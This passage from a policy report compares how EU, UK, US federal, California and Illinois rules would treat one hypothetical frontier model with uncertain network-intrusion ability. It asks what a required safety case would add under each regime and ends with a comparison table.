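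Ministers may worry that a compulsory test would delay model releases in Britain. Lidiard, Vereschak and colleagues (2026), in *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, note that companies have sometimes delayed releases there or skipped them. A delay disadvantages British users and does little to protect them from cyberattacks, because criminals can use the model from abroad. Britain therefore gains most from tests that lead the developer to fix the model everywhere.

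### One model under five regimes

Suppose a company based in San Francisco plans to release a model on 1 March 2028, and today's laws are still in force. Illinois's audit requirement will have begun by then. In testing, the model broke into three of ten well-defended simulated networks. Under the safety framework, a model that can do this reliably counts as dangerous, but the company's testers disagree about whether three out of ten is reliable. Some think better tools would raise the number. The company can't rule out that the model can do this reliably, and wants to release the model with filters that block hacking requests.

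In the EU, the company has signed the code of practice, so it must justify the remaining risk in its model report to the Commission's AI Office. If the AI Office allows a shorter version at release, the company could submit the full report as late as 22 March, three weeks after customers began using the model. The Commission could then demand changes or a recall. A safety case would repeat much of this report, and would add the most if a reviewer had to accept it before release.

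Under California's current law, the company publishes a summary of its risk assessment and the results. It can release the model on the same day it admits that it couldn't rule out the ability. If its framework promised not to release a dangerous model without adequate safeguards, the Attorney General would have to prove that the company had broken that promise. Illinois's auditor could read the unredacted test records, but it audits once a year and might report months after the release. A member of the safety team could warn California's Attorney General sooner, with protection from retaliation. Neither state requires the company to explain why three successful break-ins are acceptable, as a safety case would.

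The federal government might not see the model. If the model reached the classified threshold, the company could give agencies access from 31 January, 30 days before release, or decline. If the company had signed the accord, it would also have an outside auditor, who could criticise the release but not stop it. The Commerce Department could try export controls again, and wilfully breaching them can lead to prison. A safety case would give the company a prepared answer if officials suddenly raised an alarm, but no official has a duty to read one beforehand.

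In Britain, the company could ask the AI Security Institute to run its own attacks, which might settle the testers' disagreement. The company could also release the model without asking. The institute would be well placed to evaluate a safety case, having announced research on the method in *Safety cases at AISI* (2024), but it can't require one.

Under California's proposal, a verifier could see the network tests during development, and the state would receive the findings unredacted. Officials probably couldn't issue an emergency order, because doubt about an ability is not compelling evidence of an imminent threat, so they would have to rely on the standards. If a standard required developers either to rule out this ability or to show that their filters withstand outside attack, the company would have to supply the proof, and a court could block further development until it did. If no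 standard covered the ability, the company could release the model much as it can today. A safety case would therefore be most useful for dangers that the standards don't cover, and would duplicate the verifier's work where a standard already names a good test.

| Regime | What the company writes | Who reads it | Who can stop the model | Penalty | What a safety case would do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
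| EU | A safety framework and a model report that justifies the risk | The AI Office | The Commission, after release | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Mostly duplicate the model report, unless someone had to accept it before release |
| California and Illinois, current law | A framework and a transparency report, plus confidential summaries on internal models | The public, state officials and Illinois's annual auditor | No state official, on safety grounds | Up to $1 million per violation in California and $3 million for later violations in Illinois | Fill a gap by adding the argument that the risk is acceptable |
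| US federal government | Nothing compulsory | Agencies and an outside auditor, if the company cooperates | The Commerce Department, if export controls apply | None for declining to cooperate; fines or prison for breaking export controls | Fill a gap, if an agency had a duty to read it |
| Britain | Nothing compulsory | The AI Security Institute, if the company agrees | Nobody under an AI law | None | Fill a gap, with a capable reader available |
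| California's proposal | Proof that it meets state standards, a tested shutdown plan and quarterly computing reports | A licensed verifier and state officials | Officials in an emergency; a court could hold up further development | Court orders, and any fines the legislature sets | Duplicate tests that the standards require, and fill gaps where no standard exists |
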